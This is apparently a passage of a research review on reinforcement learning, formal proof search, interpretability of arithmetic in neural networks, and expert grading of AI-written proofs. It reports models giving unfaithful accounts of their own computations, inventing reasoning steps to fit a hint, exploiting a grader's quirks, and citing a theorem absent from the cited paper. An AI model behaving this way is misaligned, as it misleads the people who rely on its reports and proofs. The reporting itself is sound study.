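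Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used six sets of mathematics problems to compare base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each (*k* = 1), but the base models solved more at large *k*. On one set, the largest base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at *k* = 128. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right and found at least one attempt with sound reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They concluded that reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning and that the base model limits what the trained version can solve. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model did raise the limit.

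A more controlled experiment partly explains when this conclusion holds. Nobody knows exactly what is in a commercial model's pretraining data, so Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained their own small models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. On problems of the same length, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by as much as 42 per cent on problems longer than any in pretraining. Training on problems that were much too hard helped little.

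The same experiment shows how much reinforcement learning depends on the pretraining text. The researchers also set the problems in a new context, such as teachers in a school instead of animals in a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the models' skills over to the new context when it made up none of the pretraining data or only 0.1 per cent. It succeeded, even on the longest problems, when the new context made up 1 per cent of the data and appeared only in the simplest problems.

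Longer training also seems to help in some cases. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), Mingjie Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning let models solve new problems mostly where the starting model was weak. *AuXSpec* itself describes a model with 27 billion weights that learned to turn descriptions of programs into formal specifications. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3 per cent of 300 test problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7 per cent before. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. But the starting model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so this is not a comparison with pure text prediction.

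*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) convincingly explains why training can make a model worse at large *k*. If about one attempt in eight succeeds, 256 attempts will almost certainly solve the problem. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it makes the model's attempts more alike, so the model loses rare solutions to other problems. In the paper's experiments, 15 more passes through the training problems raised pass@1 from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but these gains were smaller than the losses.

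They then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. The model could at least learn what not to write from these failures, because they gave each one a reward of −1 without comparing it with the other attempts in its group.

Cai and colleagues got larger gains, again by giving models text to imitate, this time solutions they couldn't find themselves. In each of three rounds, the researchers showed five models a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems near the edge of their ability, then returned to reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below. The new versions solved 226 of the 538 cases that the base models had failed, but failed 38 that the base models had solved.

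*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got right only after training. Given 64 attempts, the model could solve all 29 even before training. Early training mainly affected formatting, and reasoning showed a modest improvement only after longer training.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write solutions to 120 competition problems and replaced its next token with the trained model's choice only where the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. Replacing about 4 per cent of the tokens raised the success rate per attempt from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised it to 13.2 per cent. Because "Alright" contains no mathematics, at least this part of the improvement must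 have come from abilities the base model already had. The rest depended on choosing the right word at the right point. When the researchers made the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate how the trained model pauses to check, its success rate fell to 4.5 per cent. With 256 attempts, the base and trained models did about equally well, at 61.6 and 61.4 per cent.

The base model therefore doesn't set a fixed limit, but ordinary training mostly makes models more reliable at what they can already do. Creating an ability, like inventing a definition, is partly a matter of degree. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. If training raises a model's chance of finding a proof from 1 in 10⁹ to 1 in 3, the model has gained a new ability for any practical purpose. The experiments suggest that training can do this for problems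 a little beyond the model's reach, if pretraining has supplied the parts. But they used fairly small models and mostly school or competition problems, so their results may not hold for the systems that proved famous conjectures in 2026.

### What search and checking add

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined this kind of training with a systematic search. Lean keeps a list of the statements still to be proved, called goals, and commands called tactics change this list. For example, the induction tactic replaces a goal about all whole numbers with two goals, the case of 0 and the step from *n* to *n* + 1. The search needs only one tactic that works for a goal, but it must then prove every goal that tactic leaves. A neural network, which has 3 billion weights according to *AI for Mathematics* (2026), proposes tactics and estimates how hard the remaining goals are, and the search spends most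 of its time on the promising branches. Successful proofs become new training data.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) reports that AlphaProof practised on about 80 million formal problems. For very hard problems, it generated variants and trained on them first, which is another way to earn rewards before finding a proof of the original problem. It solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Jiang and colleagues note that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, together scored 28 points out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal, after experts had translated the problems into formal language.

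Checking each step greatly reduces the number of attempts a search like this needs. Suppose a proof needs two lemmas, and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding each one per attempt. If it has to get both right in the same attempt, it needs a million attempts on average. If Lean can check each lemma separately, it needs about 2,000. Separate checking also helps copies of a model work in parallel, because each can take a different lemma. Google (2026) reported in August that teams of agents, working for hours or days, had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, one of them with a proof checked in Lean.

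Theorem-proving systems have come to rely more on language models trained on general text. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) presents AlphaProof Nexus, in which language models write the proofs and can call on the original AlphaProof to fill gaps. The full version, which coordinates many agents with an evolutionary algorithm, solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes the simplest version, in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a proof, Lean returns the errors, and the model tries again. The blog post *DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves 9 Open Erdős Problems Using Formal Verification* (2026) reports that this version could reproduce all nine solutions.

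In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested how far such a loop can go. In their system, also called h1, a general language model edits a Lean file, looks up lemmas and reads error messages until it submits a proof. If the proof fails, the model condenses what it has learned into notes and starts again from them. It gets no instructions on how to break up the problem. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 settled 8 of 236 problems from a collection of open conjectures. Across all their experiments, the longest successful attempts took 95 hours or more than a thousand rounds of notes. On undergraduate competition problems, h1 solved 598, while a more elaborate system using the same model solved 597 in the best of its four runs. h1 also cost less per problem.

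The comparison suggests that most of the ability comes from the language model, not the search plan built around it. The model still needs Lean's feedback, which provides mathematical information that wasn't in its training text. But it uses that feedback by reading error messages and writing notes, which are text skills. Aarhus University likewise says the strongest current systems are typically built on general language models, whether their proofs are formal or not.

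### Which of the five abilities can a reward reach?

As noted earlier, rewarding correct proofs indirectly trains a model to find key ideas. Developers can also reward short proofs. *NanoProof* (2026), an open system modelled on AlphaProof, gives a proof a reward of −*d*, where *d* is the depth of the proof's tree of tactics. But a single Lean command can work through thousands of cases, so an exhaustive search may count as shorter than an argument that uses a key idea. A later section describes a method that aims at key ideas directly.

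Applying an idea to other problems is the easiest of the remaining abilities to reward. Developers could group problems that look different but need the same idea, and reward the model only when it solves the whole group. A checker can mark every answer, but choosing the groups is harder because someone has to know which idea the problems share.

A checker is much less useful for judging concepts. Lean rejects a badly formed definition, but it accepts every well-formed one, however pointless. The value of a definition appears only in later work. *ProofEvolve* (2026) hints at a way to reward that value. Its system turns sub-proofs that Lean has accepted into patterns for later proofs, so developers could credit a pattern each time it helps. But while they can reward a theorem as soon as Lean has checked its proof, they can reward a definition only after other proofs have used it, and they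 must then divide the credit between the definition and everything else in those proofs. A definition's best uses may also be in questions that nobody has asked yet, as they were for Galois's groups. Jiang and colleagues still list concept generation among the field's open priorities.

To reward a model for explaining why a result holds, developers need a way to judge explanations. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a model is trained on final answers and then a second language model grades its complete proofs, since a correct answer can hide gaps in the argument. The paper warns that this takes more resources and that the model can learn to exploit the grader's quirks. The grader also looks for rigour and completeness, which a proof can achieve by trying all two billion ways to place the dominoes, without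 explaining why the result holds. AlphaProof's reward ignores explanation, and *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) observes that the system guarantees a correct proof but cannot explain why it proposes a particular lemma.

The reward suggested earlier for passing understanding to a reader, which depends on what people can do after reading, would take the most human time to measure. Chen and colleagues trained a model of 7 billion weights, small by current standards, for 140 steps, with 1,024 problems in each step and eight attempts at each problem, or about 1.1 million attempts in total. Reading each attempt for ten minutes would take around 190,000 hours, or nearly a century of full-time work for one person.

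## Do models form mathematical concepts internally?

Checking a proof doesn't show whether the model used a concept to find it. Researchers can try to find out by looking inside the network. Anyone who has the weights can record every number the network computes while producing an answer, but the numbers are unlabeled, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they do.

### Addition on a circle

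The best-understood case is a small transformer that adds modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 is 37 (150 − 113). Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 6 comes after 5. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually added nearly all the others correctly too.

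It does this by turning numbers into angles. The network places *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and stores the position as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). It does the same with *b* and then combines the two positions:

cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)),

sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*) = sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)).

The result is the position of *a* + *b* on the same circle. Multiplying Gaussian integers gives the same two combinations, *ac* − *bd* and *ad* + *bc*, because multiplying complex numbers adds their angles. The circle also accounts for the modulus, because adding 113 to a number moves it around the circle exactly *k* times. For example, 150 and 37 are at the same point.

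Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the right answer. One circle is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well. With *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too large is off by 14 × 8 = 112 steps of 1/113 of a turn. This is one step short of a full circle, so the answer scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too large scores about 1.4.

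A pattern like this could be a by-product that the network doesn't use, so the researchers tested whether the network relied on it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network's predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70 per cent.

### From memorising to a method

Before the network learned this method, it quickly got every training sum right but still failed on the others. It began to answer new sums correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

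Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for, so they could follow the method as it developed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, removing the five frequencies made its answers on the training sums progressively worse, so it was already coming to rely on the circles. Its results on new sums had not yet improved because the memorised answers still interfered. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the network lost the memorised answers and its accuracy on new sums rose sharply.

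The cause was weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Memorising and the circle method both predict the training sums perfectly, so prediction error does little to favour either. Weight decay favours the circle method, which needs less total weight. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network never generalised.

This is good evidence for the compression argument, if we take total weight as a rough substitute for the length of a hypothesis. The network replaced a table with a general method because the method needed less total weight. But prediction alone didn't cause the change, and the researchers had to add pressure to keep the weights small. With enough training sums the delay disappeared, which fits Gwern's point that a table of sums is worth storing only for small amounts of text.

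*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how other researchers changed the training settings and got networks that added by a different method. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the particular frequencies a network uses to chance differences among its random starting weights. So a concept found in one network may be missing from another that gives the same answers.

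### How language models add

Nanda's network only did addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for something similar in three models of 6 to 8 billion weights trained to predict general text. They found that the models store a number as a position on a line and positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. For example, the circle that repeats every 10 records the last digit, and the one that repeats every 2 records whether the number is even. A line and a circle together make a helix, and the models add two numbers by turning the helix positions of *a* and *b* into the position of *a* + *b*.

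The researchers tested this by giving a model the wrong first number and overwriting its internal state with the state the helix formula predicts for the right number. This scored 7.2 on their measure of how strongly the correct answer was restored, compared with 8.3 when they copied in the model's real internal state. The formula worked less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so these models must store more about numbers than the helix.

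Not everyone agrees that this amounts to a single method. Nikankin and colleagues had studied the same three models and concluded that they add with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules in individual neurons. Shapes inside a model are also easy to over-interpret. Researchers usually find them with a probe, a simple program trained to read some quantity from the network's activity. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the product 3 × 7 = 21 determines the last digit, so a probe that seems to find the last digit may instead be detecting this product.

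Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, therefore asked whether a probe could read each quantity, whether its values formed a definite shape, whether that shape belonged to it and not to a related quantity, and whether the model's output depended on it. For addition and multiplication in the same three models, the answer to all four questions was yes in only 46 of 1,330 cases. They consider this count conservative because each test had a strict threshold, and the shapes they found refine the helix more than they contradict it. Still, the low count is a good reason to distrust any claim about a model's concepts that is based only on a probe.

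Even when a model adds large numbers correctly, it may not be using the method taught in school. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 4 billion weights as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model seems to estimate each carry as a continuous quantity, rather than the whole number we learn to carry at school. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the quantity carried into the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to 1. When the quantity is close to a whole number, a little noise can push it over the threshold and make the digit wrong by one. A probe can often still read the correct digit from the model's activity, so the model may have the information even when its answer is wrong.

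### What a model says about its method

The clearest example of an unexpected method is how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes inside the model. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. The other handles only the last digits, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

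The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They looked inside the model during this conversation too and found the same two routes.

They suggest that the model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another. People's explanations in the training text describe carrying, and the model imitates them. But no text describes how a network should add in its internal layers, so the model developed its own method during training. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that when a model explains an answer, it carries out a new computation, which may not use the process that produced the answer. Reading more of its explanations can't establish how it got the answer, because a model may also use something it never mentions.

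Written reasoning can be more reliable, because the model reads its own steps and may depend on them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64. The researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, both in the written reasoning and inside the model. But when the problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to it. A reader who saw only the text would have trouble telling these cases apart.

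Models can also describe their own internal states accurately, though not consistently, according to experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether training can improve such descriptions, and whether a model can describe itself better than other models can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models have this advantage but doesn't count it as introspection. A model already works with its own representations, while another model would first have to translate them.

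The mismatch between how a model explains an answer and how it finds it matters less for mathematics than it might seem. Carrying the 1 explains why 36 + 59 is 95, whether or not Claude used it. Mathematicians also publish proofs that look nothing like the way they found them. If a model says that the key to the chessboard puzzle is to colour the squares, a reader can check that this explains the result, but can't conclude that the model found the answer by thinking of colour. So a model's explanations may be evidence that it can say why a result holds, but they are poor evidence of how it finds ideas.

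Tracing a model's computation gives better evidence, but it's slow and incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They traced a simplified replacement for the model, then tested their conclusions by changing activity in the real model. A long proof has thousands of words, and Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work.

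### Same structure, different surface

If a model has formed a concept rather than just memorized how certain problems look, changing a problem's appearance shouldn't affect its score much. GSM-Symbolic, a test that researchers at Apple published in 2024, turns school word problems into templates so that the names and numbers can change while the reasoning stays the same. The models of the time scored lower when only the numbers changed, and much lower when the problem included an irrelevant remark. These results were good evidence that those models relied partly on familiar wording, but they are weak evidence about the far more capable systems of 2026.

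The experiment in the previous section also changed only the surface details of the word problems, moving them from a zoo to a school, and the models needed a few simple examples of the new setting in pretraining to handle it.

Studying a model's internals can show whether it uses the same computation in different contexts. The part of Claude 3.5 Haiku that handles "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, it helps predict that a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes will end at minute 45. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When researchers replaced this part's activity with that of "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. Since the same rule works in sums,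 astronomical tables and citations, it is more than a memory of one kind of problem. But the rule is only one entry in the addition table, and nobody knows how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, had eight open models solve 3,800 problems, from school arithmetic to competition questions, and grouped the solutions by the models' internal activity alone. Two other language models then judged whether the solutions in a group shared a specific approach, such as checking a finite list of cases. The judges found a shared approach in 77 to 82 per cent of the groups, compared with 6 to 11 per cent of randomly mixed sets. When the researchers asked for a different approach to the same problem, the solution usually moved to another group in seven of the eight models, whereas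 it mostly stayed in the same group when they reworded the problem.

This fits the idea that models represent methods as well as topics. But the researchers measured the activity while each model was processing its own written solution. Two solutions that list cases will also be worded similarly, so the groups may partly reflect wording.

### Groups, rings and trees

Very little work examines how models represent the concepts of research mathematics. The closest study, Gangloff's *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), tested 201 concepts, including groups, rings and trees, in open models with up to 32 billion weights. Gangloff notes that most earlier work on mathematics inside language models concerns arithmetic, and he knows of no other study that applies these methods to abstract concepts.

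He first used a standard method to compute a "concept vector" for each concept. He averaged the model's activity at the end of many texts about the concept, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. Closely related concepts had similar vectors, but the vectors didn't show which concept includes the other. For example, an abelian group is a group in which the order of combining two elements makes no difference, so "group" is the broader concept. Using the vectors to pick the broader concept gave the right answer for 54 to 59 per cent of such pairs, which is not clearly better than guessing. Counting the words in the texts measured closeness at least as well as the vectors did.

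The vectors also don't combine the way definitions do. If they did, the vector for "monoid", which is defined as a semigroup with an identity element, could be built from the vectors for "semigroup" and "identity element". Across 14 definitions, the best such combinations accounted for only about 20 per cent of the defined concept's vector, compared with 12 to 17 per cent for randomly chosen concepts.

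A different method was more successful. Gangloff gave the models true and false statements of the form "*x* is a *c*", including near misses such as "*S*₃ is an abelian group". *S*₃, the six ways to rearrange three objects, is a group, but it isn't abelian because the order of two rearrangements can matter. He left out one structure, trained a probe on statements about the others, and then tested it on that one. In the largest model, the probe ranked a true statement above a near miss about 98 per cent of the time, compared with about 85 per cent in a model with 7 billion weights. The same probe failed when given only word counts. So the models represent which objects belong to which structures, and the concept vectors miss this because of how they are built.

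This may not show that models form concepts, because Gangloff used only 18 objects for these statements, all standard examples, and a model that had simply memorised that *S*₃ isn't abelian would pass. A group that nobody has written about, given by its multiplication table, would be a harder test. The results of Kumar and colleagues are also a reason not to assume that a model uses everything a probe can read.

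*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) comes a little closer to proofs by studying mathematical and theorem-based reasoning. It finds that different operations form separate clusters in a model's activity, and that the same word is represented differently depending on the operation it belongs to. This suggests that the models represent what a step is doing, but it doesn't show that they represent the idea behind the whole proof. None of these studies looked inside the systems that proved famous conjectures.

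### Is a method a concept?

Nanda's network learned to add modulo 113. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under this operation, but learning it doesn't amount to discovering a group, because the network has none of the abilities that Avigad counts as understanding groups. It can't even add modulo 127, because it has no symbols for the numbers from 113 to 126.

The network did learn, though, from sums alone, a correspondence that mathematicians recognise between rotations of a circle and numbers on a clock, which combine in the same way. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the work to networks trained on other groups, including groups of permutations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes the proposed common method, in which the network treats each element as an operation on space, such as a rotation, and carries out one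 operation after another. It also reports that later work found no similarities between the mechanisms for different groups, so the proposal remains in dispute. Even if the proposal is right, each network learned only one group. Much of having the concept of a group is noticing what the methods have in common, which the researchers did rather than the networks.

Asvin G. calls a concept implicit if it guides a solver's search without having a name, and explicit once it has a name, so that other people can learn it and combine it with their own concepts. The circles were implicit in the network's weights until Nanda and colleagues wrote down the trigonometry. Asvin G. suggests that interpretability could likewise turn what networks trained on proofs have learned into definitions. For the circles, interpretability recovered mathematics that people already knew, and it took a lot of manual work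 on a single-layer network.

Arithmetic is even further from an idea such as a reduction, one of the main tools of theoretical computer science. A reduction translates every instance of problem *A* into an instance of problem *B* with the same answer. If the translation is fast, a fast method for *B* also gives a fast method for *A*. To show that a new problem is hard, you have to translate a known hard problem into it. Students often translate the new problem into the hard one instead, which doesn't show that the new problem is hard. A model that represented only that *A* and *B* are closely related, as Gangloff's concept vectors do for groups and rings, would lack the direction of the translation, which is essential to a reduction. Researchers could test whether a model represents the direction by trying to reverse it inside the model and checking whether the proof changes to match, as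 the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

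## How good are the proofs that models write?

Interpretability researchers have mostly studied arithmetic and textbook concepts, so they can't yet explain how a model finds a research-level proof. But mathematicians can grade the proof for correctness, as they would a colleague's, and judge whether it brings out the idea that makes it work.

### From olympiad problems to research

In early 2025, models that gave correct answers to competition problems could rarely prove those answers. *Proof or Bluff?*, by Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues, tested leading models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and experienced judges marked the full solutions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the marks, and every other model earned less than 5 per cent. In September 2025, *IMProofBench*, by Johannes Schmitt, Gergely Bérczi and colleagues, tested models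 on research-level problems. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best of them at writing proofs, completely solved 22 per cent of the problems. About one solution in ten showed a basic misunderstanding.

Scores have risen sharply on tests that check only the final answer. FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems, many of them at research level, whose answers a program can check. Benjamin Todd, who reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, had predicted that models would score 32 per cent by the end of the year. They reached 94 per cent by September. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Zibrowius, 2026) describes 100 research questions that 49 mathematicians compiled in the spring of 2026. Five models made one attempt each and left 41 questions unsolved. Three of those models then made 20 attempts each, which left 16 unsolved. Two models with longer thinking times made three attempts each, which left 2.

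A correct answer is weak evidence of a good argument. Someone who says that sorting five items takes seven comparisons may know the counting argument or may have looked up the number. To find out, you have to ask for a proof and have an expert read it.

### Ten unpublished problems

The First Proof project tests AI on batches of ten problems from mathematicians' own unpublished research. In February 2026 the organisers published the first batch and let anyone try it for a week. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check, and the organisers couldn't always tell how much humans had helped. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, estimated that AI had solved six to eight of the problems (Johnson, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026).

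For the second batch, the organisers ran the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how four systems had 24 hours each to solve ten problems without human help. The set excludes the deepest results, because every problem had a human proof of at most eight pages. It also excludes easy problems, because the organisers first tried the problems on several strong public models, none of which solved any of the final ten within 30 minutes.

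Thirty experts refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. They rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without a further check. Referees could not rate a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions" for bad writing alone, so these ratings mostly measure correctness.

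Three of the systems were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have it check its work. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, queried once per problem.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
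| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine ratings because OpenAI's service failed while the system was working on one problem. This is why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as "six or seven". Momus also had technical faults. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, meaning they needed at most minor revisions, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Nature called the test the first to combine research-level problems, solutions absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

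In October, First Proof (2026) announced the results of its third batch of ten new problems, whose human proofs were at most 12 pages long. ProofCouncil solved nine of them for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra, the main model it now uses, solved seven on its own for $36. Each problem had at least one correct solution. Referees could now give a wrong solution a negative score, to encourage systems to submit nothing when unsure. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Siege solved three problems and declined to submit five, a harness called MerLean solved four, and Humanize, which uses the open model Kimi K3, solved none. MerLean also runs on GPT-6 Astra, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), so a harness can apparently make a model worse as well as better.

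Each batch has ten problems, and the problems are different each time, so a gain of two could be luck. But the best systems clearly can prove most results of this size, and a single query costs a few dollars.

### Ideas the referees noticed

First Proof also has evidence about ideas, because the referees wrote reports as well as giving ratings. Problem 3 of the second batch is a good example. Some weights add up to 1, and each is kept independently with probability *p*. The problem is to find the values of *p* for which the total weight kept is at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights are. The value 0.4 fails. With three equal weights, at least two must be kept, which happens with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, less than 0.4.

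Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, wrote that the most important step was noticing a connection with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. The conjecture says that if *n* numbers have a non-negative sum and *n* is at least 4*k*, then the number of groups of *k* with a non-negative sum is at least the number of groups of *k* that include one particular number. Earlier work on a weak form of this conjecture settles the question about weights for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

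ProofCouncil reduced the problem to a condition that is, after a trivial rescaling, a case of the same conjecture. It didn't identify the conjecture, so it missed the known result and the whole range up to 10⁻⁴⁶. But it proved the inequality for *p* = 1/*k*, and for *p* = 2/*k* when *k* is at least 6, the latter with an argument that the referees considered new. Identifying the conjecture should have been easier than finding that argument for a system trained on so much mathematical literature.

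ProofCouncil did better on Problem 5, which concerns a randomly fluctuating quantity that gets an abrupt push whenever it crosses zero. The contributors had to show that the quantity can settle into at most one long-run pattern. They thought the push was too irregular for the classical methods, so they spent four to five weeks developing another approach. ProofCouncil used one of their technical tools differently to show that the push has only a small effect, which allowed it to use a classical method. Its proof also gave a stronger intermediate result than the human proof. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

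Problem 7 was to determine whether a space built from ways of pairing up letters can always be shrunk to a point. All four systems found a counterexample. Most of them verified the counterexample by calculating quantities that would be zero if the space could shrink. ProofCouncil recognised the space as a sphere, which explains why the answer is no, because a sphere can't shrink to a point without tearing. A referee remarked that most topologists would choose this approach.

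A correct proof can also fail to convey its key idea. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four to five months on work that led to their proof for Problem 6. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found a flawless proof for $11 using the same general strategy, but one referee described it as having "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Another referee found that the UCLA system's proof was routine to check but offered little insight. Both systems had presumably found the key idea, or something equivalent, but a reader would have trouble extracting it from their proofs.

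These cases are evidence that models can find the key idea, the first of the five abilities, and they show that models are uneven at the second, saying why a result holds. They do not test concept formation. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal yet for measuring whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

### Detail in the wrong places

Tao complains that AI-written mathematics often "dwells at length on trivialities" and hurries past the most interesting and novel parts, or even obscures them. He adds that it often fails to relate a result to earlier work or to give an overview that helps readers decide whether to read on.

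The First Proof referees repeatedly complained that the proofs spelled out easy steps and skimped on hard ones. In Problem 9, the UCLA system justified a step with "because (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1". In Problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote lucidly about the easy material, but at the crucial step it gave a vague paragraph and cited important works that were irrelevant to the claim. In Problem 4, it quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed this theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem.

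These proofs have two different faults. In Problems 4 and 8, the model had no argument for the hard step, and the writing hid the gap. In Problem 9, the proof was correct, but the model misjudged what a reader would need. Better provers should leave fewer gaps, but they won't necessarily be better at judging what readers find difficult. The third batch fits this expectation. ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems, but First Proof reports that a third of its solutions received negative average scores for exposition. Referees judged the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's solutions and in only four of GPT-6 Astra's.

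Current models can write proofs well, but they don't do so reliably. The referees thought that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 1 was perhaps slightly better written than a typical human solution, although it left out essential citations. On Problem 7, one referee called ProofCouncil's solution the closest to something "written by an actual mathematician".

Models are particularly weak at writing overviews of their proofs. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 summarized its strategy in a way that one referee called misleading at best and possibly just false, though all the technical details were correct. A person who had written those details could normally explain how they fit together. Similarly, Claude's explanation of how it did addition was a good description of a method it hadn't used. The faulty summary may have a more mundane cause, such as being left over from an earlier draft,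 but it would still mislead anyone reading for the idea.

Missing citations deny researchers credit and deprive readers of useful context. In Problem 1, two solutions closely resembled techniques from the work of the logician Dan Turetsky but didn't mention him. A citation could have led readers to the motivation for the technique and its other uses. Some citation checks are easy to automate. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proof writing in theoretical computer science, compares each statement that a model cites from earlier work with the original before scoring the proof.

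Tao also worries that polishing a proof removes the "natural friction" that shows readers where the difficulties are. This worry is harder to test. His evidence is partly personal, since he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through those frustrating papers. The Fields Medallist Martin Hairer, quoted by Johnson, has a related complaint that a model "somehow doesn't write in an honest way".

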